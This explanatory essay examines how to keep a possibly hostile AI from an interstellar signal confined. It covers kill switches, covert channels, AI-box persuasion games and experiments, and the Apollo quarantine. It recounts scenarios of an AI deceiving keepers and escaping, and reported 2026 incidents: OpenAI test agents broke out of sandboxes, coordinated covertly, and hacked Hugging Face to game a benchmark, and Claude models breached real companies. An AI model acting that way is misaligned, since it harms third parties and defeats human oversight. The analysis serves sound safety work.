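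A decoding laboratory could apply both principles with an electrical switch outside the computer. A spring would pull the contacts open, and an electromagnet with its own small power supply would hold them closed. If an operator pressed the stop button or the magnet's supply failed, the contacts would open and the computer would lose power. The switch would have no data connection, so no software could operate it. It would also have to disconnect every backup battery, because an uninterruptible power supply would otherwise keep the computer running.

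The team could add a timer that opens the switch after eight hours unless two people renew the run. The machine would then stop even if nobody noticed a problem. In some experiments, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is another reason to keep the software from controlling the switch or its timer.

Stopping a decoder is much easier than making a reactor safe. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the cooling system needs a reliable power supply. At Fukushima in 2011, three reactors had already shut down when the tsunami cut off the power for cooling, and their cores melted. A computer needs no electricity to stay off, so the laboratory doesn't need the backup generators that the nuclear rules require. A backup that started automatically would also defeat the purpose of the switch.

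Without power, the computer soon loses its working memory, along with any evidence there of what the program was doing. The team can reduce this loss by recording activity on a separate device during the run. The disks keep their contents, so a program stored there could resume if someone restarted the machine. False alarms would waste some computing time but would rarely do other damage, so operators could use the switch on slight suspicion.

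### Keeping faults from spreading

A shared supply can also spread damage, even without a hostile program. A short circuit in the decoder might trip a breaker that feeds the disks holding the original recording. A surge from a lightning strike might reach both machines. Brief dips in voltage could disturb a calculation without stopping it, and the team might then spend days trying to explain a translation that it could not reproduce. Guri and colleagues noted that power-line filters exist mainly because electrical noise from one device can make another malfunction.

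A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama showed the danger of shared cable routes. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to material around the cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor. Some of the plant's backup systems were nominally independent, but their cables ran close together. American regulators later tightened the rules for separating such cables.

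Two of a decoder's circuits can fail together, even with separate breakers, if their cables share a duct. An *isolation transformer* passes power between two coils through a magnetic field, without a direct electrical connection. This helps contain some faults, but it does not hide the computer's activity, because changes in the computer's power draw still affect the current on the mains side.

### Mains, battery or generator

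The choice of supply depends on which of these risks matters most and how much power the decoder needs.

| Supply | Information on the wiring | Cut-off | Electrical faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered mains | A suitable filter weakens signals, but slow changes in load still reach the building's wiring | Simple, if the switch also disconnects any backup battery | Breakers and surge protectors limit faults, but the system still depends on the shared supply |
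| Battery inside the shielded room | No power cable leaves the room once the charger is disconnected | Needs a switch inside the room; the power also ends when the charge runs out | Mains surges cannot reach the computer, but the battery can catch fire |
| Local generator used only by the decoder | No connection to the building's wiring, but current in the cable and engine noise vary with the load | A switch on the output works at once; stopping the fuel is slower | Mains faults cannot reach the computer, but the generator's own voltage may vary |

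A battery offers a small decoder the most complete separation from the mains. One that stores 5 kilowatt-hours could run a 500-watt desktop computer for ten hours, which would be plenty for a program that draws pictures from a message like Heller's. The team would charge the battery between runs, because a charger connected while the computer was working could pass changes in the computer's load to the mains. Operators outside the room could work the switch through an optical fibre, which carries no electric current.

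Large AI models need far more power. A server with eight of the chips that run them can draw about 10 kilowatts, which would drain the same battery in half an hour. At that load, a generator would burn very roughly 70 litres of diesel a day, and the cooling equipment would need additional power. Training a model on the signal might take days or weeks, and a filtered mains supply with an independent switch may be the only practical choice for that long. The laboratory would then have to accept some risk of leakage through the wiring.

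Even a battery does not remove every electrical connection. Shielded rooms normally have an earth connection for safety, and the lights, ventilation and fire alarm may have their own cables. To get the full benefit, the laboratory needs a filter or a separate supply for each of these. A separate supply still leaves other covert channels open. Guri and colleagues listed earlier experiments with sound, light, heat and magnetic fields, including low-frequency magnetic signals that passed through metal shielding.

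### When pulling the plug is too late

Turchin objected to the common idea that people can stop an AI by pulling out its power cord. He thought people overestimate their control over AI, and argued that an AI could deceive its keepers as easily as an adult deceives a child. If it reached the internet, it could earn money, order goods, and hire people who didn't know who employed them. By the time anyone tried to switch it off, it might no longer depend on the original computer.

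In an earlier version of the argument, Turchin described how this might happen. The AI promises its owner immortality and asks for information about human biology, so the owner connects it to the internet. It then asks for a laboratory and about a million dollars. The staff unwittingly make microbes that the AI can control, and the AI moves itself into microscopic computers, so disconnecting the first machine would not stop it.

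The scenario assumes technology that nobody has demonstrated, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on microscopic computers, because an ordinary copy on another server would also survive the loss of power. For most of Turchin's story, though, the AI needs its first computer, and its keepers have to grant each request. They could stop it by cutting the power before it had a copy or a working substitute elsewhere. Turchin's objection is therefore strongest against a laboratory that gives the AI a network connection and relies on the power switch to correct that mistake later.

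A power cut also can't undo the spread of information. Garrett warned that nobody can take back a signal's content once people have copied it widely. He also expects that in most realistic cases the raw data, or the means of obtaining them, would be widely available before anyone understood them. Other groups could then run the same message program on their own machines, which one laboratory's switch couldn't turn off. The switch also couldn't recall an email already sent or reverse a decision that officials had made after reading a false translation.

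If nothing has left the isolated machine, cutting its power stops the program completely. Even after a leak has begun, cutting the power quickly can limit it. If operators do so ten seconds after an alarm, a leak of 1,000 bits a second will release 10,000 more bits, or less than half a page of text.

The power switch is useful only if people are willing to use it. Hippke and Learned imagined a computer on the Moon fitted with remote-controlled bombs, a far more drastic measure than a switch, and still expected an AI inside it to persuade people to let it out.

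## Whether people can keep a persuasive system confined

### The computer on the Moon

Hippke and Learned designed their thought experiment to favour the people confining the AI. Only a small group within a government has the message, and it keeps the message secret. The message contains an AI that promises to learn the group's language and answer its questions. The group builds a computer in a box on the Moon to run the AI, and adds any safety devices it likes, such as remote-controlled fusion bombs. The AI can only exchange text with the group.

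The distance doesn't stop the AI's words from reaching the Earth in 1.3 seconds. The AI begins by offering a cure for cancer in return for a 10 per cent increase in its computing capacity. Accepting seems rational, but the keepers are then trading with the AI and have no obvious point at which to stop. If the cure turns out to be a design for microscopic robots, they have to decide whether to build something they don't understand. One night the AI offers a cure to a guard whose daughter is dying of cancer, and asks for a small favour. Then the secret leaks, and some people want to free the AI for religious or philosophical reasons. Perhaps a majority comes to agree with them. Hippke and Learned doubted that a democratic government could resist most of its people, and they expected any dictatorship to fall eventually.

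Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. People run the program.
2. They converse with it.
3. It can offer or threaten something that matters to at least one of its keepers.
4. The keepers are able to release it.
5. The chance of release is above zero in every period.
6. Therefore, someone eventually releases it.

The argument doesn't apply to a group that decides not to run the program, although another group that has received the same signal might run it. Hippke and Learned themselves preferred to take the risk.

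They thought that running the AI without conversing with it would bring no benefit. That is roughly true of a library that only answers questions. But a team could run the AI without replying and still learn, for example, whether it displays pictures or a language lesson before it asks for anything. The team could also put a fixed list of questions to it and ignore whatever it asked in return.

What an AI can offer a guard in exchange for a favour depends on what it knows. A program from another civilization would arrive knowing nothing about human diseases or families, and would have to learn about them from its keepers or from material they gave it. The guard also couldn't check a promised cure before doing the favour. The AI could get around this by first giving away something that people can check without trusting it, such as a proof of an unproven conjecture. Its medical claims would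 then be harder to dismiss, though a correct proof would not reveal its intentions.

Threats have a similar weakness, because a confined AI can carry them out only after its release or with the sender's help. But Hippke and Learned pointed out that even a one-line message saying the sender will blow up the Sun tomorrow could cause widespread panic, whether or not it was true.

Whether keepers can release the AI depends on how the team divides the work. For example, a guard on Earth can't open a box on the Moon. Neither the bombs nor a power switch can stop a copy on another computer, so the team has to guard the recording of the signal as carefully as the machine. If the people who talk to the AI can't reach the recording or change the machine's connections, the guard with the sick daughter can help the AI only by influencing colleagues or by carrying out its instructions at home.

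### Does release have to happen eventually?

Let p be the chance that someone releases the AI on a given day, provided nobody has done so already. If p stays the same, the chance that the AI remains confined for n days is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that someone has released it by then is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives P for three values of p.

| Daily chance of release | After 30 days | After 1 year | After 10 years |
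|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 4% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 31% | 97% |
| 1% | 26% | 97% | more than 99.9% |

If the daily chance p is constant and above zero, the total risk P approaches certainty as the run gets longer, so Hippke and Learned were right about an experiment that never ends. But what happens "eventually" need not happen in an experiment that ends after a month. At a daily chance of 0.1 per cent, a team can run the AI for up to ten days and keep the total risk below 1 per cent.

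The conclusion can also fail for an endless experiment if p falls fast enough. If p is 0.1 per cent on the first day and halves every day, the daily chances add up to 0.2 per cent, and the total risk never exceeds that. Release is certain in the long run only if the sum of the daily chances is infinite. Even then, P can rise very slowly. If the chance on day n is 0.1 per cent divided by n, the sum grows without limit, but P is only 0.9 per cent after ten years and takes around 10³⁰⁰ days to reach one half.

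The conclusion therefore doesn't follow merely from the chance being above zero in every period. Hippke and Learned needed the stronger premise that the chance doesn't shrink too quickly. They didn't argue for that, but it is plausible, since it is hard to see why the chance would halve every day. Keepers might become more careful with practice, or talk to the AI less often as they run out of questions. But they might also become bored, or grow fond of the AI, while it learned more about them.

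Nobody could measure p in advance either. If p is constant, a team that goes 300 days without a release can be about 95 per cent confident that p is below 1 per cent. To be equally confident that p is below 0.1 per cent, it would need about 3,000 days without a release, or more than eight years. Even that record would be misleading if the AI were waiting for a better opportunity.

The political part of the argument has a different gap, because the fall of a government wouldn't by itself release the AI. The next government may also want to keep it confined, or the machine may no longer exist. Public pressure would matter most if the experiment went on for years and many people believed the AI could cure them.

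### Boxed AI and the role-played games

Researchers had debated boxed AI for years before Hippke and Learned imagined one on the Moon. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea under the name *oracle AI* in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They were interested in it because giving a very capable AI acceptable goals had proved harder than expected. If nobody can be sure what goals an AI has, restricting what it can do is an obvious alternative. People who received an AI program in a message would be in a worse position than a developer on Earth, because they would have had no influence on its goals.

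Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found considerable problems with every control method they examined, but they thought an AI limited to answering questions might be safer than an unrestricted one, though still potentially dangerous. Hippke and Learned cited their paper to support a stronger claim, that even well-designed boxes are useless.

The best-known evidence that an AI could persuade people to release it comes from a game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, devised it in 2002 for people who insisted that nothing an AI typed could make them let it out. He played the AI and the other person played its gatekeeper. They talked in a private text channel for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky paid the gatekeeper if the gatekeeper didn't release him. Nathan Russell, who played for $10 in March 2002, and David McFadzean, who played for $20 that July, both let him out.

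Yudkowsky wrote a full set of rules after the second game. The AI player may lie and manipulate but may not offer real money or make real threats. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily agrees to the release. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count, nor does getting them to accept a dangerous blueprint. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking and can't destroy the AI before time is up. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that the cure has arrived and works.

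He later reported three more games, against people who had offered him thousands of dollars if he succeeded. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, with a record of three wins in five games. Other people have played since, with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reported winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI, and called escape much easier than most people assume. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a player describes giving in. In *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection*, someone who played the AI describes losing despite a carefully prepared strategy.

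Yudkowsky's rules let the players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more, and he has never published his transcripts. His reason was that readers who saw the winning argument would say it wouldn't have worked on them. But the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether that argument would work outside a game. A gatekeeper might have given in because a win for the AI would draw attention to a danger that both players took seriously, an argument nobody could use on the keeper of a real AI.

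The games are an adequate answer to the claim that prompted them, because if a person can sometimes persuade a determined gatekeeper in two hours, nobody can safely assume that a more capable AI never could. But they give no useful estimate of p. Yudkowsky chose his opponents, so his five games were not a random sample. Even if they had been, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

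The conditions also make the gatekeeper's job easier than a real keeper's in some ways and harder in others. A real keeper would have to resist for months, possibly against something far more persuasive than a person. But they would have much more to lose than $20 by giving in, and could ask colleagues for advice, test the AI's claims and end the conversation. Yudkowsky's rules assume that one gatekeeper has both the power and the right to release the AI, which a sensible laboratory would never allow. He suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers, and one in which the AI also wins if it gets them to accept a harmful gift, but said he had no time to run these variants. He also said that players who wanted to pretend the AI had come from an interstellar signal should discuss this beforehand.

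### How persuasive current AI systems are

Experiments on AI persuasion now involve thousands of people, and researchers publish their methods. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison with skilled humans. It covers four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

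In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. A program then paired each of them at random with an AI or a human persuader for a text conversation, which typically lasted about 14 minutes, and they rated the position again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders, which were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, moved people about 13 points further than the control conversation did, a larger effect than any of the human groups had.

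| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

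The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent in the human groups.

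The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

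The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the fundraisers increased it by 7 pence.

Unlike trained keepers, these participants were paid volunteers who had no instructions to resist, no reason to suspect their partner, and at most £1 to lose. A keeper would know that the AI's aims were unknown and that giving in could be disastrous. Someone whose support for releasing the AI rose by the average 13 points, from 5 to 18 out of 100, would also still be firmly against it, so the shift should not be read as a 13 per cent chance of release.

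A keeper might talk to the AI for hundreds of hours. If keepers could act alone, the AI would only have to persuade one unusually receptive keeper, not the average one. Time away from the AI might help, though second thoughts wouldn't undo a connection the keeper had already opened. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable.

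The experiment in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) is smaller but closer to a keeper's situation. In it, 120 people made decisions with the help of an AI, which had a hidden goal in half of the cases. In one scenario, participants were setting up a website with a coding assistant that tried to get permission to read and change everything in their home folder. Across four scenarios, the AI with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4 per cent of the time. When a second AI read the conversation and privately warned the user about signs of manipulation, the rate fell to 30.4 per cent, even though the second model was weaker than the first.

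The warnings made people slightly too cautious. Assistants with no hidden goal succeeded 8.6 percentage points less often when the second AI was present. In the website scenario, though, users who became suspicious of a justified request often suggested a safer way to meet it, such as pasting in the relevant text instead of opening a folder. A keeper asked for a network connection might similarly offer to look up one fact and type it in.

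Wachowiak and colleagues also tried giving the AI information about each user's personality and knowledge. This did not significantly improve its success rate, although the sample was too small to rule out an improvement. Hiding the guard's family circumstances from the AI may therefore help less than one would expect. Even with the warnings, nearly a third of the manipulation attempts succeeded. That is hundreds of times the 0.1 per cent a day in the example above, but participants were making pretend decisions with nothing important at stake.

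A system may also be able to persuade its keepers of false claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) describes experiments in which several leading models, when allowed to lie, substantially raised people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as lowering it. Participants who heard the AI argue for a theory trusted AI more afterwards than those who heard it argue against one. Telling the models to use only accurate information greatly weakened their ability to mislead, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. A laboratory could give its keepers similar corrections after every shift if someone knew which claims were false. It could also instruct an AI decoder to be accurate, but it would have no reason to expect a program sent by a stranger to obey.

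These results apply to a message program only by analogy, because it would have to learn persuasion from the people it was talking to. It might be worse at this than today's chatbots or much better, and no experiment so far indicates which.

### What the safeguards cost

The simplest safeguard is to limit the length and format of the AI's answers, which reduces both what it can argue and what it can leak. The experiment with the slowed-down AI suggests that even a loose limit of about 50 words every minute and a half removes its advantage over skilled humans, though it would still be as persuasive as a trained debater. Allowing only yes-or-no answers leaves almost no room for argument. The drawback of such limits is that the team can't ask the AI to explain itself and would get very little out of a galactic library.

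A less severe version separates the people who talk to the AI from those who decide what happens to it. The second group would read a case written by the first and never see the AI's own words, so an argument that depends on a long personal conversation would be much less effective. This makes decisions slower, and someone in the first group who has come to sympathize with the AI may write a very persuasive case for it.

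Requiring several keepers to agree before releasing the system can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose each of three keepers has a 10 per cent chance of favouring release at some point during the run, and their opinions are independent. The chance that all three favour release is 1 in 1,000, while the chance that at least one does is about 27 per cent, which is the risk if any of them can act alone. But keepers who hear the same arguments and talk to each other may all be persuaded together.

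Having more keepers also means that more people know the secret. If each has a 1 per cent chance of going to the press in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent for ten people and 39 per cent for fifty. Hippke and Learned's story of public pressure begins with such a leak. The team could avoid leaks by working openly from the start, but it would then face public pressure immediately.

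A fixed end date limits the time in which something can go wrong. It works only if the team running the system can't extend it, and they will probably want to. If the limit were ten days, the AI might not have enough time to learn the language, and an AI that understood the deadline could promise its most valuable answer for the day after. The team could announce the date beforehand and leave any extension to people who have not taken part in the conversation, but they would have to accept that some of their questions would never be answered.

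Destroying the machine after the run removes that copy of the AI and everything it has learned about its keepers. But the recording would remain, so someone could start the program again later. The team would also lose the chance to ask the AI further questions, for example if a cure it had provided turned out to have a dangerous side effect.

The team could restart the AI before each session from a copy saved just after it learned the language. It wouldn't need the lessons again, but it would remember none of the conversations since then, so it couldn't build up a relationship with a keeper over many weeks. The keepers would still remember earlier sessions, though, and the AI couldn't work on a problem that took longer than one session.

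All these measures make the AI less useful. Hippke and Learned's argument is strongest for the most useful arrangement, an unlimited conversation with no end date. A team that only wants to know whether a message contains a workable telescope design could accept nearly all of the restrictions, but one that wants a permanent adviser could accept very few.

### Whether it would be right

Hippke and Learned also asked whether it is ethical to imprison a sentient being that expresses "incredible pain" caused by small manufacturing errors in the box. They raised this as another way an AI might win over its keepers, but the question would matter even if the AI posed no danger. If the program can suffer, running it may be cruel and destroying it may amount to killing.

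The keepers couldn't find out whether the program feels pain by asking it. A program could describe pain because it feels pain, because it has learned that such descriptions move people, or because it is imitating something in its lessons. The claim about manufacturing errors is easier to check. If the sender specified how the computer should behave, the team can test whether its own version behaves that way and repair it if it doesn't.

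The team could pause the program and save its state while they checked. A pause would presumably stop any suffering, and unlike destroying the program, it would let the team run it again under better conditions. But someone could release the saved copy. Restarting the AI before every session is also a problem if it is a mind, because each restart would erase its memories.

Societies sometimes confine people who have done nothing wrong, for example to stop an infection from spreading. They usually justify this by the danger to others, keep it as short as they can, and owe the person decent treatment in the meantime. Similar conditions could apply to an AI of unknown origin, and a short run would meet them better than permanent confinement. Before starting the machine, the team would do well to agree on how to respond if the AI claims to be suffering. A keeper who hears such a claim alone,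 with no agreed procedure for reporting it, may decide that releasing the AI is the only decent option.

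## What containment has achieved in practice

Containment can fail in four main ways. The barrier may be missing or wrongly set up, it may break, something may get out along a path that the designers permitted for another purpose, or a person may carry something across the barrier, knowingly or not. These failures need different remedies, so a stronger sandbox doesn't help if someone has left a network cable plugged in.

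No laboratory has had to contain an unknown signal. The closest precedent is NASA's quarantine of the first people and rocks to return from the Moon. The record of containing ordinary software is much longer. In the summer of 2026, two AI companies described how their systems had escaped from their test environments.

### The Apollo quarantine

In July 1964, five years before the first landing, American scientists and officials met to consider whether astronauts might bring living organisms back from the Moon. According to the chronology in the National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002), they could not rule it out. They recommended keeping the astronauts in strict quarantine for at least three weeks and examining the samples behind "absolute biological barriers". NASA built the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston for this work, and a team at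 Baylor University wrote a 547-page protocol for it. Under the protocol, staff would expose animals, plants and cell cultures to lunar material and release the rocks only after the tests had found nothing harmful.

The plan depended on getting the astronauts to the laboratory without opening their capsule to the outside. A crane would lift the capsule out of the Pacific with the crew still inside. In October 1966 the planners discovered that no American aircraft carrier had a crane rated to do this in high seas, so the astronauts would have to climb out while the capsule floated. The capsule would also release air into the atmosphere on its way down. NASA looked into filtering that air but decided the 30-pound filter was too heavy.

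David Sencer, who chaired the committee overseeing the quarantine, protested to the head of NASA that the rest of the expensive containment chain would be useless if lunar organisms escaped during the recovery (Compton, *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, NASA's official history, 1989). NASA provided isolation garments for the astronauts and had them vacuum up the dust, but the capsule still vented and opened at sea, and NASA knew that this stage had no barrier.

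The rules also put preserving human life ahead of the quarantine. Staff would break quarantine if the capsule began to sink, if a major fire broke out in the crew's quarters, or if an astronaut became too ill for the laboratory to treat. The last exception undermined the plan, because a severe illness would have been the clearest sign that an astronaut had brought something back.

The laboratory was not ready either. CTV News reported that an inspection in October 1968 found 82 problems and another in December found about 140. The gloves staff used to handle material in sealed cabinets cracked and leaked, and the autoclaves, which sterilize equipment with steam, kept filling with water. According to the National Research Council's chronology, technical staff considered the final rehearsal in June 1969 as unsatisfactory as the one in March, but the laboratory's temporary director called it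 a success and certified the building.

Gloves and autoclaves failed again after the Moon rocks arrived, physically breaching the containment barrier. On 1 August a glove ruptured, and two technicians had to join the astronauts in quarantine. Four more followed on 5 August after an autoclave leaked.

Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University, reconstructed the Apollo 11 quarantine from archives in *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes* (2023). The study's most widely repeated number is 24, but reports differ on what it refers to. The Deccan Herald reported that 24 workers were exposed to lunar material in the weeks after the landing. *After Returning From The Moon, The Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined* (Felton, 2023) reported that 24 people had been in quarantine by the end.

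The second reading fits the other records better. NASA's *50 Years Ago* counts 20 people in quarantine besides the three astronauts, only six of them because of breaches. Time's *Space*, from August 1969, gives the same total of 23. Most of the 20 were doctors, cooks and other staff who had always planned to be there. But six undercounts the exposures because it omits an accident on 25 July. Buzz Aldrin had let a film magazine fall onto the lunar surface, and a photo technician who handled it in Houston found black dust on his hand. CTV News reported that four colleagues were exposed with him, which brings the total exposed to 11. According to Compton, the technician was already in quarantine, which would explain why he is not among the six.

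A larger accident happened with the Apollo 12 samples. On 2 December 1969, a cut glove exposed a room full of people to lunar dust. Eleven of them went into quarantine, but others ran away before the guards arrived. If the dust had been infectious, those who ran would have carried the infection out of the building, even though the rest of the barrier was intact.

Degroot concluded that "the quarantine protocol looked like a success only because it was not needed." He also judged that any lunar microorganisms would probably have escaped. Nobody can test that, since it depends on what the organisms would have been like, but it is hard to dispute given the open hatch in the Pacific. He found that officials had privately expected the quarantine to fail. The scientists at the 1964 meeting thought it could at most slow the spread until someone developed a countermeasure, but NASA claimed much more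 in public. Degroot described the failures as largely hidden, which is only partly true, since Time reported ten contamination alarms, most of them false, and named one of the technicians.

NASA dropped its lunar quarantine in April 1971, after tests on material from three missions had found no life. To simplify these tests, the planners had decided to look only for infectious organisms rather than any form of life. A team deciding whether to release a decoded message would also be tempted to test for whichever harm is easiest to define.

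The scientists who wanted to keep the rocks clean also had different priorities from those who wanted to protect the planet. By late 1970, while the quarantine was still in force, staff were handling samples in cabinets of nitrogen at slightly more than the outside pressure. Any leak would blow outwards, which protected the rocks from contamination but left the staff exposed.

### Sandboxes in everyday use

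Ordinary sandboxes have a very good record compared with Apollo. Almost every web page contains a program that a stranger wrote, and the browser runs it as soon as the page opens. Google's Chrome has run such programs in a sandbox since 2008. Cloud companies also isolate their customers' software. By 2020 Amazon was using small virtual machines to handle trillions of requests a month, many from unrelated customers sharing the same computers. Nearly all of this software runs without any known escape.

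Escapes still occur. In March 2025 the security company Kaspersky discovered that spies had been getting out of Chrome's sandbox to attack Russian journalists, universities and government bodies. That same month Broadcom, which owns the virtual machine maker VMware, fixed faults that let a program break out of a virtual machine, and said that attackers appeared to have used them already. In both cases the barrier itself was faulty, and attackers found the fault before the manufacturer did.

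The record is good in large part because most of the programs are not written to escape. A page that shows the weather does not attack the browser, so a billion such pages reveal little about how the sandbox would perform against a program that did. The record also depends on repairs that the software's makers release every few weeks, which an isolated decoder would not receive automatically. The team would have to carry each update across the air gap or accept that its sandbox gets weaker as people outside discover more faults in it.

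### Malware that crossed air gaps

The best-known program to attack an isolated network is Stuxnet, which was discovered in 2010 after it damaged Iran's centrifuges. The Center for Internet Security's *SATAn Targets Air-Gapped Computers with Data Theft, Spying* states that someone physically planted it on the equipment. Stuxnet could spread on USB sticks, so a person very probably did bring it in, but the public evidence doesn't establish who did or whether they knew they were carrying it.

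Stuxnet also escaped its makers' control and spread much further than it needed to. By the end of September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran. It did little harm to most of them because it was built to sabotage one particular arrangement of industrial equipment.

In 2021, the security company ESET reviewed 15 years of attacks on air-gapped networks and counted 17 sets of malware built for the purpose. All 17 used USB drives and attacked computers running Windows, according to SecurityWeek. Four appeared in 2020. WeLiveSecurity (2021), ESET's news site, attributes all 17 to well-resourced groups that pursue chosen targets for long periods, and several have links to governments.

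The count in *Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022) includes only malware that sets up a hidden, offline way for an attacker to communicate with the isolated computer. It excludes, for example, a virus that reached an air-gapped machine by accident and never communicated with an attacker. The paper also distinguishes between connected and offline systems. In a connected system, an infected computer with internet access passes data between the attacker and the USB drive. An offline system has no such computer, which suggests that the attacker had someone on site to handle the drive.

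The review counted tools rather than break-ins, so one tool might have entered a single building or hundreds, and some of the 17 may never have reached their targets. The count also can't include tools that nobody has found. The review does show that the known attackers all relied on people moving drives back and forth. A write-once disc that never leaves the room would close that route.

WeLiveSecurity reported that, up to 2021, no publicly disclosed attack had used the more exotic methods that researchers have demonstrated, such as sending data through the power cable. This is some reason to deal with USB drives before power lines. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because malware on a USB drive leaves files for investigators to find, while someone who reads a signal from outside the building may leave no trace.

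### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. On 26 August it published a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to find and exploit faults in software. Each agent worked in its own sandbox and was supposed to have no access to the internet or to other agents. But it could install software from an internal package store, which had an internet connection to fetch new packages. For the test, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure what the models could do.

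The problem had started two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. Nobody had planned for this use, but the agents didn't have to break anything to do it. According to OpenAI's technical report, they all shared a login to the store, which the company had given them so that they could install packages. By 26 May some agents had also exploited a fault in the store to reach the internet, and at that point the barrier itself had failed.

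People at OpenAI saw signs of this several times. One team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test that was using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working. Investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of the store. The investigators took it offline and closed the routes they knew about.

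Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had got back on the internet through a different, previously unknown fault and built a new message board. Over the following days, they found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. They used these, together with unknown faults in the company's systems, to run their own code on 41 of its dataset servers. They also took full control of at least one machine and copied four private collections of code.

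Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, after its agents had also taken control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and later quarantined the weights of the main model involved.

The agents attacked Hugging Face to find answers to their test, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they carried on for days because they believed the test would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

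This is uncomfortably close to an AI decoder's situation. An unknown signal may be impossible to read, and a capable agent that keeps failing to read it would have a reason to look elsewhere, such as for another team's translation. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. A decoding team could at least accept "no reading found" as a result, so that the decoder can finish without finding one.

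The agents also exchanged information between separate sandboxes through a service the sandboxes shared. A comparison between real and shuffled signals depends on preventing this kind of exchange.

OpenAI reported that the monitors it uses to read its models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it in hindsight, and the people who received the alarm of 27 June let the test continue. A new rule addresses that weakness more directly by stating that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

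Most of what outsiders know about this incident comes from OpenAI. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the missed warnings of May and June, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats as the main news in the technical report.

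Some agents in the technical report were deliberately given internet access. On 13 May one of them used a stranger's exposed login to search Hugging Face for a file. On 26 May others used six exposed logins to create material on the site, including a small program for relaying web traffic. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this activity to the July break-in. Because these agents were allowed to use the connection, their misuse of it is evidence about how far one can trust a connected agent, but not about whether isolation works.

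### Tests that were never cut off

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations. According to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026), the cause was a configuration error that had left the models connected to the open internet. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that the models "broke out" of their testing environment, which is misleading because there was no barrier between them and the internet.

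In the tests, a model had to attack a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reported that all three models mistook the real systems for part of the simulation. An instruction not to harm anyone outside the test would do little to prevent this, because a model that treats everything it can reach as simulated may not apply the instruction to real systems.

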